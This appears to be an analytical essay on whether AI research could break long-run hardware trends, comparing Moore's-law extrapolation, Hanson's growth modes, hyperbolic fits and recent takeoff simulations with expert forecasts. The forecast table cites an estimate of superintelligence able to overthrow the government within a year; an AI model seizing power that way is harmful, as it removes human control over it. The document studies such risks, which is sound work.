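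Adding causes to a model can make its forecasts worse, as happened when Nagy and colleagues combined time and production in one model. Extra variables make it easier for a model to fit noise in the data.

The trend has also continued through large changes in what produced it. Engineers replaced the underlying technology four times, by Kurzweil's count, and went from drawing circuits by hand to designing them with software. If each replacement had the same unknown chance of working, with every value of that chance equally likely beforehand, four successes out of four would imply a five-in-six chance for the next. This probably overstates the odds, because people chart the technologies that kept improving. The speed record for crewed jet aircraft, by contrast, has stood since 1976. Growth also continued after each replacement, but not at the same rate.

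Psychological research on forecasting is a more general reason to trust the measured curve. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. In Yudkowsky's example, people who want to know when they will finish their Christmas shopping should ask when they finished last year, because those who picture where and how they will shop give earlier dates and are wrong more often. Planners who know a project in detail are also often less accurate than outsiders who know only how long similar projects took. A detailed story about machine researchers redesigning their own chips is an inside view, the kind of forecast that was less accurate in these experiments.

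### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Economists learned in the 1970s that a well-measured curve can fail. The Phillips curve, which A. W. Phillips found in British data in 1958, shows that inflation tends to be high when unemployment is low. It suggested that governments could get more people into work by accepting a little more inflation.

Suppose unemployment is normally 5%, people expect 2% inflation, and each point of unemployment below normal adds half a point to inflation. As long as people keep expecting 2% inflation, the data will show 3% inflation when unemployment is 3%. A government that sees this pattern and holds unemployment at 3% will get 3% inflation at first. Then workers and firms come to expect 3% inflation and allow for it in wages and prices, so the same unemployment rate brings 4% inflation, and later 5%. The pattern held only while expectations stayed the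 same, and the new policy changed them. In the United States in 1975, unemployment and inflation were both above 8%.

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a line fitted to old data can fail as soon as someone acts on it. To predict what happens under a new policy, he said, an economist should model what the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and derive the observable relation from that.

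For chips, the visible relation is between performance and calendar time. The thinking speed of researchers corresponds to expectations. That speed hardly changed while people did the research, but it would change once machines took over. Yudkowsky wanted to model the physical difficulty of making a better chip because it stays the same whoever does the work. He wrote that progress "should be a function of the engineers", not of how often the Earth goes around the Sun.

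The Lucas critique gives a reason to doubt a curve, but it doesn't predict how far the curve will shift or when. Economists had to estimate how quickly people revise their expectations before they could judge the size of the effect. For chips, the quantities to estimate are the returns to research and the share of the work that has to wait for factories and experiments.

### Minds a million times faster

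Yudkowsky uses an extreme case to argue that the calendar can't be what drives progress. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at no more than 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation in the brain also gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires. Yudkowsky concludes that thinking a million times as fast as a person should be physically possible. A mind at that speed would live a year every 31 seconds, and the period from Socrates' birth to Turing's death would take about 21 hours. Such minds seem very unlikely to still need 18 months, or 1.5 million subjective years, to design the next generation of chips.

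A defender of the curve could reply that making chips also takes physical work, but this reply relies on a causal model and so concedes the main point. If the next generation needed six full three-month wafer runs one after another, and nothing could shorten or replace them, these minds would still need 18 months. That argument depends on what the work consists of, and it would fail if better planning cut the six runs to three.

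The example shows that the pace depends on researchers to some extent, but it is little help in predicting the pace at the speeds that matter first. If researchers worked at only twice human speed, delays at an ordinary fab could obscure most of the effect.

### Whether difficulty would have to jump

Kurzweil's answer in 2001 seemed to imply that chips would become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them, so chips would keep improving on the same calendar schedule. Yudkowsky calls this a "specific unsupported miraculous irregularity" in the difficulty curve. Human engineers improved chips at a steady pace for decades, and for that pace to continue, the difficulty would have to start to rise much faster just as machines took over the work.

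Assuming that doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress, Bloom and colleagues' baseline implies that each doubling of chip performance made the next about 15% harder. Machine research effort could double whenever chip performance doubled, in which case each doubling would have to make the next 100% harder to keep the doubling time constant. Similarly, if machines multiplied research effort tenfold within a year, the next doubling would have to become ten times as hard in that year.

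An exact match of this kind would be a strange coincidence, but the old trend line could roughly hold without one in three ways.

Part of the work of improving hardware may never have depended on thinking speed. Fab delays have always existed, and they would become the main constraint once thinking stopped being one, even if the difficulty of research stayed the same.

Chipmakers may also have kept the trend regular by treating it as a target, as Yudkowsky suggests Intel did. If so, the smooth curve would be a poor guide to how hard the next doubling is, with or without AI.

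Finally, the shrinking of transistors could have caused both the rise in difficulty and the arrival of AI. Training AI that can do research took enormous computing power, which became affordable only after engineers had shrunk transistors to a few atoms across. AI would then start doing chip research just as the easiest way of improving chips ran out. Something like this may be happening now, since transistor density has been rising much more slowly than it used to. If human engineers alone would have slowed to a doubling every six years, AI that tripled their pace would restore the doubling every two years. This is the most sensible reading of Kurzweil's remark that superintelligence would supply the fuel.

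Even then, the trend line would hold only while improvements in machine researchers happened to balance the rising difficulty of improving chips. If the researchers kept improving and difficulty did not keep pace, chips would soon rise above the line. Yudkowsky adds that difficulty might well jump at some later point, but that machines would first make all the improvements available before that jump.

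But an extrapolation can look successful even if the balance isn't exact. If AI made transistor costs fall 50% faster than before for a decade, the result would still be within Farmer and Lafond's ten-year error bars.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson uses a different curve, the growth of the world economy over two million years. In a 1998 paper he described it as a sequence of exponential "modes", each far faster than the one before. In a 2008 passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson said new modes began with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He suggested that another transition was perhaps overdue, and that it would take a few years at most and lead to a doubling time of a week to a month. Yudkowsky says the 1998 paper forecast a month to a year.

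The table rounds Hanson's doubling times, and its last column shows such a forecast, made by applying each past speed-up to an economy that now doubles every 15 years.

| Transition | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up | Next doubling time, if repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains to human hunters | 34 million years | 230,000 years | 150-fold | 37 days |
| Hunting to farming | 230,000 years | 900 years | 260-fold | 3 weeks |
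| Farming to industry | 900 years | 15 years | 60-fold | 3 months |

The first row compares the growth of brains with the growth of an economy, so only two of the speed-ups concern the same quantity. Even if all three are fair examples, they are far too few to justify a forecast as precise as a week to a month. If the speed-ups are random draws from one bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the best guess for the next doubling time is about six weeks, but the 95% range runs from about one day to more than four years.

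The record shows that growth rates have jumped by a factor of 60 or more, and people living just before a jump could not have seen it coming in their own growth figures. A farmer in 1700 who extended the trend of the previous five thousand years would have missed the Industrial Revolution. So taking the outside view doesn't always mean extending the latest curve, and on Hanson's reading of history it means expecting a break.

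If the economy doubled every month because it kept adding workers that run on computers, total computing power would have to rise far above its present trend. But price-performance might not rise above its own trend, because the growth could come from building more chips of the same kind.

### Forecasts that reach infinity on a date

Other forecasters fitted long-run growth with one hyperbola instead of several exponentials. The best-known attempt appeared in *Science* in November 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted estimates of world population over two thousand years with the formula

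population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the calendar year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. They gave a margin of error of about five and a half years either way. That Friday passed with a little over 8 billion people alive.

The formula worked well for some time after they published it, as a comparison with United Nations estimates shows.

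| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For three decades, world population was larger than the formula predicted. But population growth had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, and from about 1975 it was slower than the formula required. Someone who watched only the total would have seen nothing wrong until the mid-1990s, about twenty years later.

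The forecast failed because births per woman fell, from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two now. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, more people have more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. Output per person stays at subsistence, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives a hyperbola much like von Foerster's. Once families used rising output to live better instead of having more children, more food no longer led to more people, and the hyperbola ended. Sandberg also cites the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who suggests that parents now invest more in each child, so technology could keep accelerating through better-educated people instead of more of them.

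With Kremer's model, a forecaster in 1960 could have known to watch births per woman, which the fitted curve doesn't include. The model also explains why some economists expect AI to restart hyperbolic growth. A richer society doesn't necessarily have more children, but it can buy more computers, and if those computers do research, higher output again means more researchers.

The date at which a curve reaches infinity is also very sensitive to recent data. On von Foerster's population curve, the number of years left equals 0.99 divided by the current growth rate. At the 2.1% growth of the late 1960s, infinity was 47 years away, around 2015. At the 1.3% growth of 2000, it was 76 years away, around 2076, and at the 0.85% growth of 2025, it is 116 years away, around 2141.

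In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman improved on such fits by building randomness into the equation. In his model of world output since 10,000 BC, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks push it up or down, and their effects carry forward. Each simulated future reaches infinite output at its own date, so the model yields a range of dates instead of one, with a median of 2047.

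Adding randomness to a growth model shows how uncertain its forecast is, but the forecast still depends on the form of the curve. In Roodman's fit, the growth rate rises roughly with the square root of output. Without shocks, output on such a curve becomes infinite after a time of about two divided by the current growth rate. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, so that would happen in about 67 years, in the 2090s. The long-run fit gives an earlier date because growth over recent decades has been slower than the model predicted. The equation treats that slowdown as a run of bad luck, but a forecaster has to decide whether it is instead a sign that the old relation has ended, as it did for population.

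The early data are also too imprecise to show whether growth followed a single hyperbola or Hanson's sequence of steady modes. Estimates of world population in 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 10 million, and estimates of output are even less certain. The hyperbola predicts that growth will keep speeding up, while Hanson's modes predict a jump followed by steady growth at the new rate.

Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run and could collapse as well as explode. Sandberg quotes a similar view, that such infinities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". For population, that change was a slowdown in growth.

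### Which past cases count as similar

Everyone who takes an outside view of AI has to choose past cases to compare it with, and people choose very different ones.

| Past cases | Who chose them | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing per dollar over the past century | Kurzweil | The trend continues |
| Animal brains, humans, farming and industry | Hanson | The economy doubles every week to month |
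| The first life and the first human minds | Yudkowsky | Progress far outside the old range, with no figure |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | A commenter in an online discussion | Nothing happens, since such beliefs have never come true |

Hanson defends his list partly by arguing that people have measured economic growth and that it sums up the effect of every invention. His debate with Yudkowsky begins with tools that people use to improve other tools. Hanson argues that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on world growth. He thinks anyone who predicts another should therefore have to explain why it won't run out like the rest. Yudkowsky also quotes him as saying that the distant future is "just the wrong place to try new things", and Hanson wants forecasters to use concepts that have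 already proved useful on familiar problems.

Yudkowsky thinks Hanson lists the wrong comparisons. Farming "sets too low a standard" because farmers had the same brains as hunters. Changes in the process that does the designing are, in his view, better comparisons. Natural selection takes hundreds of generations to spread one useful mutation through a population, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of parts in a day. A machine redesigning its own thinking would be another change of this kind.

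Yudkowsky mainly objects to relying on the outside view. Experiments have shown that it beats the inside view at predicting when people will finish this year's Christmas shopping or a software project that resembles earlier ones. It should do worse when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another, and one sign of such a case is that everybody finds a different comparison obvious. People who disagree about causes can look for evidence that bears on each cause, but Yudkowsky doesn't know what they can do next if they disagree about comparison cases.

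This argument has some merit. Bloom and colleagues' measurements of research effort supported Hanson's 1998 objection to Yudkowsky, but left most of the acceleration Yudkowsky argued for intact. No comparable measurement could show whether AI is more like farming or the first human minds. But causal modellers face a similar problem, because they have to choose what to measure, and that choice determines whether the returns to research come out above or below 1.

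Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that his own gave only a direction, "way up", and no numbers. He also criticised Hanson's model of copied human workers for leaving out faster, larger and better-designed minds. Hanson replied that every model has to leave out important factors, and that leaving one out doesn't imply it is small. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the factors Hanson had left out would all push growth up. That is true of the three he named, but Hanson's model also covers fabs and experiments in less detail, and these would slow growth.

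The measured curve is the better guide to hardware as long as people do most of the research, because its errors have a known size and no causal model has outperformed it over that period. After that, it is still useful as a baseline, but its error bars are no longer reliable because they come from decades when humans did the research. Hanson's history is good evidence that a jump in growth is possible, but it can't give the new doubling time to within a factor of a thousand or show that AI will cause the next jump. Hyperbolic fits show that growth can accelerate while every step of a feedback loop keeps working, but the dates they produce deserve very little weight.

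Given the returns to research and the amount of work that can't be hurried, a causal model can predict which way chips would depart from the trend, but not when. Yudkowsky told the science journalist John Horgan that "smarter-than-human AI breaks your graphs" (*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). He also said that no graph tracks progress towards AI that can strongly improve itself, so nobody can use one to tell whether such AI is near or far.

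## How forecasting models carry hardware through the transition

Since 2023, forecasters have turned causal arguments like Yudkowsky's into simulations that produce dates, but only some of these simulate chip research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) and Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy model hardware as responding to AI's effects on research and the economy. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) holds computing power fixed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes a ready-made projection of computing power as an input.

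| Model | What sets hardware progress | Main result | Most sensitive assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson (2023) | Research effort, which AI increases | About three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them | How much more effective compute the second AI needs |
| *GATE* | Investment, which AI makes more profitable | AI that can do all tasks in 2034, at median settings | How much effective compute that AI needs |
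| Forethought | Nothing, since computing power stays fixed | 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under one year | Returns to software research (*r*) |
| AI Futures Project | A projection from outside the model | About five years from full automation of coding to superintelligence, in the median run of December 2025 | How quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments |

### Models that simulate chip research

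Davidson splits the forecast into a distance and a speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between training AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and training AI that can do all of them (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Davidson's best guess for this gap was a factor of 10,000. The speed comes from simulating AI spending, software research and hardware research together. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* include the feedback in which better AI makes computing cheaper.

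In the simulation, hardware follows the same returns-to-research relation that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for Moore's law:

*H* ∝ *Q*^*r*

Here *H* is price-performance, *Q* is the cumulative input to hardware research, and *r* is about 5. If *Q* grows 7% a year, *H* grows about 40% a year, because 1.07^5 is about 1.40. If AI then doubles the yearly additions to *Q*, *H* grows about 93% in the first year, because 1.14^5 is about 1.93. AI takes over research tasks gradually in this model, so price-performance can depart from its trend before AI can do all of them.

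Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* adds that Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after the three-year transition. A three-year transition is only slightly faster than recent trends would produce. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, and at those rates effective compute grows 10,000-fold in 3.4 years. If budgets stayed flat and only price-performance and software improved, the same growth would take about six years. Whether the forecast requires much faster chip progress therefore depends mostly on spending.

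Spending is what *GATE* models most carefully. Investors pay for more computing, which makes AI more capable. AI then automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment. In outline, the stock of computing grows each year by

investment × price-performance − computing lost as old chips retire

*GATE* also includes adjustment costs, which make a rapid build-up more expensive than a gradual one, so investors in the model can pay to avoid delay. In real chip production, money removes only some of the delay. A company can pay for several fabs at once, but each wafer still takes about three months to process.

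With Davidson's original settings, the 2023 model put AGI in 2040. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating it for the faster growth in computing and algorithms since then moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Updating the trend inputs can therefore shift the forecast by about a decade without any change to the feedback equations.

### Models that take computing power as given

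Forethought's simulation starts when AI can do all of an AI company's software research, and it holds the available computing power constant. The outcome depends on three quantities: how much faster software improves right after automation (2 to 32 times), the returns to software research (0.4 to 3.6), and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). The simulation runs many times, drawing each quantity from its range. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude counts as one year of progress. Forethought gives a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in under a year.

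With chips fixed, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose software at first improves eight times as fast as its recent trend, so that the first doubling takes about a month. If *r* is 1.2, software improves by ten orders of magnitude in eight and a half months. If *r* is 0.7, it improves only about 50-fold in the first year, and progress keeps slowing. Both values are well inside Forethought's range for *r*.

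A fixed stock of chips also limits how many experiments researchers can run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models this limit with a formula that, with equal weight on both inputs, is

pace of progress = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ (rho) means thinking can't fully replace computing. With ρ at −0.2, a thousand times as much thinking makes progress 10 times as fast, and no amount of thinking makes it more than 32 times as fast. With ρ at −1, the limit is twice as fast. Near the limit, more thinking adds little, but doubling the computing power nearly doubles the pace.

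The AI Futures Project's model lets computing power grow, but along a curve that its builders supply. A reader who went through the model with them summarised its core in equations equivalent to these:

effective compute = *C* × *S*

growth rate of *S* = research effort × *S*^(−β)

*S* is software efficiency, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Research effort depends on coding, computing power for experiments, and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). More computing power helps by allowing larger training runs and more experiments. The AI has no effect on *C*.

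At the median settings of December 2025, improvements in research taste alone would not accelerate progress, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. They were enough to accelerate it in 38% of simulations. Many of the other simulations still reached superintelligence, partly because computing power kept rising.

The supplied curve for computing power can change the result substantially. When a reader adjusted how quickly coding ability improves, the time from automated coding to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the model's builders attributed this mainly to the transition starting later, when computing power grows more slowly on the curve.

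METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and likewise assumes that computing power keeps growing at its current rate. Most of its simulations show research output rising 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

An outside projection can also rest on a hidden assumption that can't hold for long. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, projects that global AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so the company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year. The forecast runs only to December 2027. A company that began with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and increased its share at that rate would own all of it in less than six years.

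### When the shortcut fails

Modellers leave out faster chip research because they expect the software loop to run in months, while new chips and fabs take years. This is reasonable for a short explosion. If software improves a thousandfold in one year while global computing grows 2.25-fold on its old trend, a model that holds hardware constant underestimates their combined growth by about a third of an order of magnitude out of more than three. A model that keeps the old hardware trend but ignores AI's effect on chips has an even smaller error, since few AI-designed chips would reach data centres in that time.

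The approximation gets worse when the software loop can't sustain itself. Suppose research effort is proportional to *C* × *S*. If computing power doubles *c* times and software efficiency doubles *s* times in response, then in the long run

*s* = *r*(*s* + *c*), which gives *s* = *rc*/(1 − *r*)

Each doubling of computing power eventually brings one doubling of software efficiency at *r* = 0.5 and four at *r* = 0.8. Assuming fixed hardware is therefore most misleading when *r* is slightly below 1, because software then greatly amplifies any improvement in chips, even though it does not take off by itself.

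Such transitions can also last long enough for chip research to matter. The AI Futures Project's median run took about five years, during which fabs could bring in a new process and build many chips designed by AI. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that it underestimates the chance of a transition in under ten years because it leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Partly for this reason, Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, raised the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%.

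The August 2026 version, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), still left these feedbacks out. Another builder, Brendan Halstead, wrote that including them would make transitions of five years or more quite unlikely. To compensate, Halstead capped each simulated transition at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with all four options equally likely. The caps allow for faster hardware, but they are judgements, and the model has no equation for how chips would shorten the transition.

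The shortcut of assuming that computing power stays on its past trend is no help in forecasting hardware itself. A model can predict an enormous rise in AI capability and still show computing power on its old trend in 2035, because its builders chose that trend as an input.

### A forecast from 49% yearly growth

A simple calculation shows how much the missing equation could matter. If price-performance keeps growing 49% a year, Epoch AI's recent figure, it grows 1.49^5, or about 7-fold, in five years. If AI makes chip research four times as fast after year two and buyers benefit immediately, the last three years bring twelve years' worth of progress, and the total gain is 1.49^14, or about 270-fold. If the benefits reach buyers a year late, the old pace lasts three years and the faster one only two, so the gain is 1.49^11, or about 80-fold.

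The fourfold speed-up is an assumption, not an estimate. The table shows the five-year gain under other assumptions.

| Speed of research after year two (old speed = 1) | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| 4 | 270 | 80 | 24 |
| 10 | 350,000 | 9,600 | 270 |

Making research ten times as fast with a two-year delay yields the same gain as making it four times as fast with no delay. Anyone who predicts a large hardware gain within five years therefore needs to estimate the delay about as accurately as the speed-up.

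A fourfold speedup is already a demanding assumption. In the earlier Jalapeño example, instantaneous design would have made chip development only 2.7 times as fast, because 14 months of work remained after tape-out. Reaching fourfold would require AI to shorten that work too, or to make each generation a larger improvement over the last.

Rising difficulty would also gradually reduce the speed-up. If AI raised research effort fourfold once and effort then stayed level, an *r* of 5 would reduce the 270-fold gain to about 64-fold. To keep progress at four times its old pace, effort would have to reach about ten times its year-two level by the end of year five. If thinking made up 60% of research input, as in Forethought's note on hardware, and were the only input to increase, it would have to rise about 50-fold.

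The 49% annual rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 36 to 66%, which implies a gain of about 5- to 13-fold over five years on trend. With the fourfold speed-up and no delay, the same interval implies about 75- to 1,200-fold, because faster research compounds any error in the starting rate. Much of that range exceeds the 100-fold efficiency gain that Davidson and colleagues think is left in the current type of chip.

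### Current forecasts and the parameters behind them

Experts' published forecasts are mostly about when AI will take over research or surpass people, not about chips. They matter for hardware because they suggest when human researchers would no longer be driving the old trend.

In the table, a "superhuman AI researcher" means AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, who published the November forecast with Halstead, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

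| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Survey of AI academics | Median of 2047 or 2116 for AI that outperforms people, depending on the definition |
| February 2026 | METR | Median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation of AI research |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | Lifland, Kokotajlo and others | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 |
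| 13 November 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI equal to the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| November 2026 | Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | One-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year |
| 27 November 2026 | Kokotajlo | More than 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
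| 27 November 2026 | Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | About 20% chance of the same; median of 2040 for full automation |

The change between August and November came from the initial speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied most on a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's most aggressive, their August model had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance.

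When they then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved to February 2027. It moved later again when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The model had been wrong about how much AI was already speeding up software research, which is a reason to distrust its dates, whether as too early or too late. The METR figure is also one company's overall rate of AI progress, so it provides little evidence about how much faster anyone is designing chips or developing manufacturing processes.

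Patel changed position for a related reason. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress on problems with checkable answers will extend to AI research itself. This argument applies better to circuit design than to chip manufacturing, because a computer can check a circuit within hours, while a new manufacturing process has to be tested in a fab.

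Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about *r* and the scarcity of computing for experiments. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said the crux was whether AI can keep improving for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data before progress stalls. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. In Forethought's terms, Kokotajlo expects *r* to stay above 1 and the ceiling on experiments to be high.

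Nobody has a good measurement of how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour and today's computing power. The AI Futures Project's model uses this speed as an input, and Lifland's 90% interval for it runs from 2 to 201 times the present pace. At the low end, more chips would be almost the only way to speed research up much further. At the high end, software could improve a great deal before anyone needed more chips.

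Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also indicate how much experiments matter. They roughly estimate that limiting AI capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example had been using 64%, so the limit cuts its research computing by about three-quarters. If its total computing grew 3.4-fold a year, its research computing would return to the original amount after about 14 months. On these figures, much of the delay is the time hardware growth takes to undo the cut.

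Construction delays help explain how Erdil can put a 20% chance on an explosion before 2029 but still have a median of 2040. If software progress stalls on existing chips, further progress has to wait for more computing power and for economic changes that take longer. Erdil's forecast may also have moved closer. Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both just left Epoch AI, has a chapter headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", though AGI and full automation may not mean exactly the same thing.

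*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano's figure from Patel's summary. This figure is harder to assign to one parameter. An explosion within a year would leave almost no time to build new fabs, so the figure implies confidence that software can advance a long way on existing chips.

### Signs that hardware has left its trend

Signs should appear first in chip development, then in the chips on sale, and last in the number of fabs. Each sign also has an ordinary explanation that observers would need to rule out.

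| What to watch | What would suggest a break | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from first design work to tape-out | It halves across many companies and keeps falling | Simpler chips, or more reuse of old designs |
| New manufacturing processes | They arrive well under three years apart, or each raises density by much more than 15% | A delayed process that arrives just before the next |
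| Performance per dollar | It grows faster than 66% a year across at least two generations | Lower profit margins, or buyers switching to chips that were already better |
| Speed on real AI work | It rises faster than before on new chips running the same software | Better use of existing hardware |
| Time to build and equip a fab | It falls far below the past average of 682 days | Faster permits, or sites with much of the work already done |

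Peak arithmetic speed is becoming a less reliable measure of hardware. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* explains that companies now split AI work between GPUs suited to different parts of it, which gets more useful work from the GPUs without changing their peak speed. Some newer chips also replace the usual separation of processor and memory, and a few have a particular AI model built into the silicon. One alternative to FLOP/s per dollar is Epoch AI's index, which also counts memory and communication between chips.

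Rising sales are weaker evidence because they may reflect only higher spending. Halstead noted in August that the AI Futures Project had not updated its computing projection since December 2025 and now expected more spending than the projection assumed.

A larger break in the trend would be detectable sooner. If price-performance normally grows 49% a year, with yearly shocks as large as those in Farmer and Lafond's transistor data, a doubling of the pace would be detectable with 95% confidence after about a year and a half, and a 50% increase in the pace after five or six years. These are minimum times because they assume the old rate is known exactly. One good hardware generation would not be enough evidence of a break, since performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, without an intelligence explosion.
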